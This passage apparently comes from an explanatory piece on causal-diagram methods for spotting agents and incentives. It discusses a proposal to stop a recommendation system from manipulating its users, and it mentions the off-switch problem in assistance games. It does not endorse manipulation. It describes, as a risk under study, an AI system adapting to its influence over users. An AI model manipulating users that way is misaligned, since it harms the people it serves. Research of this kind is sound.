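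Another of their examples is an ambiguous diagram. To stop a recommendation system from manipulating its users, Everitt and colleagues had proposed scoring it by the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of by actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that the effect of this change depends on how the designers obtained the model. If they trained it on past clicks, a change in how posts sway people would change the predictions and then the system's choices, so the system would still be adapting to its influence on people. If they built the model another way, the system might not be. The original diagram doesn't show how they obtained the model, so it looks the same in both cases.

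The method is reliable only under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. It also fails on the assistance games used to model the off-switch problem, because the human and the robot share one payoff and the method therefore assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the diagram of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the method implies that the mouse wants to be in a particular square. If it leaves out the mouse's choice instead, the method labels the mouse's position as the decision, even though slipping also affects that position.
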